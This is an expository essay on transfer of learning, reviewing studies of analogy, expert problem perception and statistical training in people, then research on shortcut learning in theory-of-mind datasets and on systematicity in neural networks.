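The advantage disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the problem. Without a hint, 11 percent of those who had compared the stories solved it, as did 10 percent of those who had not. After a week, the figures were 7 and 6 percent. Most students in the half-hour groups could still use the stories once they got the hint, so they had not forgotten them.

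The comparisons may have been part of the trouble. Students often wrote that both stories had a hero who saved the day, which is true but does not help solve the tumour problem. Comparing two examples can only rule out features that they do not share, so an irrelevant feature that they do share, such as the hero, remains.

Catrambone and Holyoak therefore asked more pointed questions, such as why it mattered that the soldiers all arrived at the same time. They also added a third example, about an aquarium, and reworded the tumour problem to mention rays arriving "all at once". A week later, 17 of 23 students solved it without a hint. The improvement was large, but the group was small, and the researchers had changed several things together. Their questions also pointed to the deep structure, so the students did not have to find it themselves.

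### Teaching learners to see deep structure

Beginners may already know which words in a problem are important, so pointing them out may not help. Chi and VanLehn describe a study in which six graduate students in physics and six beginners circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The two groups circled the same words in 19 of 20 problems. But when experts and beginners said how they would approach the problems, their reasons had nothing in common. Beginners mentioned things in the text, such as pulleys and friction, while experts mentioned things they had to work out, such as that a problem compared a situation before and after some change.

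Chi and VanLehn suggest that experts get from the words of a problem to its deep structure by combining features. They propose teaching this directly by having learners first work out what several features determine together, and then ask how the results are related.

In their example, a 5-kilogram cart starts from rest, rolls down a ramp without friction and reaches the bottom at 2 metres per second. The student has to find the ramp's height, *h*. Calculating the energy at the bottom from mass and speed gives ½ × 5 × 2², or 10 joules. The energy at the top is mass times gravity times height, or 5 × 9.8 × *h*. With no friction, the two energies are equal, so *h* is about 0.2 metres. The same two steps work for a pendulum.

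The method might also help when two problems look alike but require different principles. In one pair, both problems give the same description of a man lowering himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a weight. One problem is to find the tension in the rope, and the other is to find how fast the man hits the ground. Beginners group the two together, but experts separate them because finding the tension requires an analysis of forces and finding the speed requires an analysis of energy.

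In subtraction, a pupil who never borrows sees both digits in a column but ignores which one is on top. Under this proposal, the teacher would have the pupil say, before writing anything, whether the top digit is at least as large as the bottom one.

Chi and VanLehn call their hypothesis speculative, and they support it mainly by reinterpreting earlier studies, some with only a handful of participants. Applying it also requires finding out what experts in each subject combine, which the experts may not be able to explain. But there is good reason to want something beyond more practice. They cite a study of students who had each solved about 1,000 mechanics problems. The students' skill at solving the problems did not correlate with their understanding of ideas such as force.

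### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

People sometimes transfer a rule much more easily. The law of large numbers is the rule that the larger a random sample is, the closer it is likely to be to the population it came from. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught it to adults and high-school students in sessions of about 25 minutes.

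One group read four pages about the law and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70 percent were blue. The typical error in estimating that share falls from about 23 percentage points with a sample of 4 gumballs to about 9 with a sample of 25. Another group read three worked examples about objectively measurable things, and a third group did both. All 347 participants, including those with no training, then wrote answers to questions about everyday life, 15 of which called for the law. Some questions plainly involved chance, such as one about slot machines. Others were about measurable things, such as car repairs, or matters of taste, such as which college to choose.

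| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence statement of the law | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The worked examples were all about measurable things, but they improved answers about chance and taste just as much. In a second experiment, the researchers divided 166 undergraduates into four groups. One group had no training, and the other three had the full training, each with examples of only one kind. All three trained groups used statistical reasoning in 72 to 81 percent of their answers, compared with 53 percent for the untrained group.

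This looks far more encouraging than the tumour experiments, but the test was easier in one respect. Trained participants read in the booklet that the law might help with many of the problems, so they did not have to notice its relevance unaided. The hint cannot explain the whole improvement, since people who got only the one-sentence statement and encouragement to use it did no better than untrained people. Fong and colleagues also point out that testing immediately after training probably helped participants apply the law to new problems.

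They later asked, with no such hint, why a businesswoman who returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent is usually disappointed. If every restaurant serves an excellent meal one time in four, she will be disappointed on three return visits out of four, even if the chefs and kitchens are as good as before. Only 5 percent of students who had never taken statistics gave this kind of explanation, compared with 80 percent of technical staff at a research laboratory. Nearly all the staff had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses, but they also differed from the students in other ways.

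In a 1991 follow-up, Fong and Nisbett tested how long the transfer lasts. They trained people with examples from one subject and tested them on that subject or another, either immediately or two weeks later. At first the training helped equally with both. After two weeks, people did as well as before on the subject they had trained on. They did worse on the other, but still better than untrained people.

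A newly learned rule can also become a pattern that people apply too widely. On seven questions in the 1986 study, participants could wrongly complain that a large sample was too small. Training made little or no difference on four of them, but on the other three, about 16 percent of trained people made this mistake, compared with about 10 percent of untrained people.

### Removing shortcuts from training data

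Developers can give a model far more practice than any pupil gets, but they still have to choose the problems carefully. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about what people in a story believe. Suppose Emma puts beans in a crate and leaves, and Jack moves them to an envelope. To say where Emma will look for them, a reader has to keep track of what she saw. A harder question is where Jack thinks Emma will look.

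Computer-generated stories often allow an easier method than reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. In Hi-ToM, a collection of questions about such stories, choosing the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left gives the right answer 95 percent of the time.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model in three ways on ExploreToM, a collection of questions with shortcuts. Its score on new ExploreToM questions rose from 49.5 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Its score on Hi-ToM, which it had not been trained on, fell from 38.5 percent to between 31 and 33 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved on ExploreToM and got worse on Hi-ToM.

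They also trained two versions of the larger model on OpenToM, a dataset in which they had found no shortcuts. One learned to match the given answers directly. The other wrote out its reasoning and was rewarded for correct final answers and the right format.

| Test | Before training | Trained to match answers | Rewarded, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, new questions | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
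| ToMATO, a collection of conversations | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Clean data alone was not enough, since the model that learned to match answers got worse on the conversations. The rewarded model improved on all three tests even though nobody marked its reasoning. This does not contradict the theory that rewarding answers favours shortcuts, because that theory applies only when there is an easy shortcut to find.

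The ranking of the methods also depended on the data. On ExploreToM, the larger model scored highest when it was trained with rewards without writing out any reasoning, and lowest when it reasoned first. On OpenToM, the order was reversed. A developer who chose a method by its score on the data with shortcuts would have picked the one that scored worst on the other dataset.

The two sets of results don't allow a fair comparison between clean data and data with shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues did not test the models trained on clean data on Hi-ToM, and Hi-ToM has such a strong shortcut that a score on it is a poor measure of reasoning. The rewarded model's improvement on unfamiliar collections is better evidence of reasoning. The researchers also changed a word or two in a story so that the right answer changed, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". The rewarded model's score fell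 by 8 points, while the score of the model trained to match answers fell by 17.

"Clean" here means that a search found no shortcut. The researchers asked a language model to suggest possible shortcuts, turned each into a simple program, and flagged a collection if any program beat guessing by at least 20 points. They also checked whether features such as an option's length correlated with the right answer. They flagged four of the eight collections, so a developer following their advice would give up half the available data. They estimate that language models miss about 20 percent of simple shortcuts, and the number of subtler ones they miss is unknown.

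### Training on many small languages

Another approach is to keep changing the problems so that memorised answers become useless. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried this in 2023 in response to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn had pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They called this *systematicity* and argued that neural networks did not explain it.

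Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages. Each had four words for coloured discs and three words for instructions, such as one meaning "repeat three times". The network saw some examples from a language and then had to interpret a new phrase. A word could mean red in one language and blue in the next, so remembering its old meaning did not help. In the examples, one colour word appeared only on its own, but the test required the network to combine it with instructions. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic on the test phrases.

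Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that network on 100 other phrases from the same kind of language. It was always right on 51 of them, whichever words and colours they used. It was sometimes wrong on 24 and never right on 25.

In English words, one phrase the network often got wrong was "red surround green after green thrice". Here "red surround green" means red, green, red, and "after" puts whatever follows it first, so the answer is three greens followed by red, green, red. The network had got the same phrase right when every colour in it was green. The answer to that version is six green discs, so a network that put them in the wrong order would still be right. Like 58 − 32, the all-green phrase has an answer that some wrong rules also produce.

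Lake suggested shuffling the order of the examples in case the fixed order was lowering accuracy. Shuffling raised the network's accuracy on the phrase from 46 to 64 percent, or from 70 to 86 percent if another possible reading of the phrase also counts as correct. Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own. With the examples in their fixed order, it was 62 percent when that colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow.

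The clearest failures came from changes to the rules. In training, every instruction had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour three times, but not nine times or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training had included both shorter and longer outputs. A network trained on an equal mix of lengths struggled to generalise at all.

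These results make sense given what the training rewarded. Changing the meanings of the words made memorising them useless, but a procedure that worked only for the lengths used in training still earned full marks. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases. Most people who can repeat a colour eight times can surely repeat it nine times, but they might well make mistakes on "red surround green after green thrice".

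### Building the rule in

More varied training could remove the problem with lengths, but it would still cover only some of the ways new problems can differ. Penalising large weights can also help, as weight decay did in the grokking experiments, but it favours whichever successful procedure needs the smallest weights, which may not be the rule.

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They imagine a language with only four sentences, each saying that *a* or *b* stands in some relation to *a* or *b*. A mind could store the four as a list and never make a mistake. But this would not explain why the list has all four sentences, since a list of three would be just as easy to store. A system that builds each sentence from two names and a relation can form all four unless someone adds a restriction.

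Someone who needs a guarantee can build the rule in, as the designers of a pocket calculator do. If they build it correctly, the calculator will borrow whenever a subtraction within its range requires it, and practice examples can't change that. This only works if somebody knows the rule and can write it down. People have done this for subtraction, but nobody has managed it for recognising Covid in an X-ray or working out what Jack thinks Emma believes.
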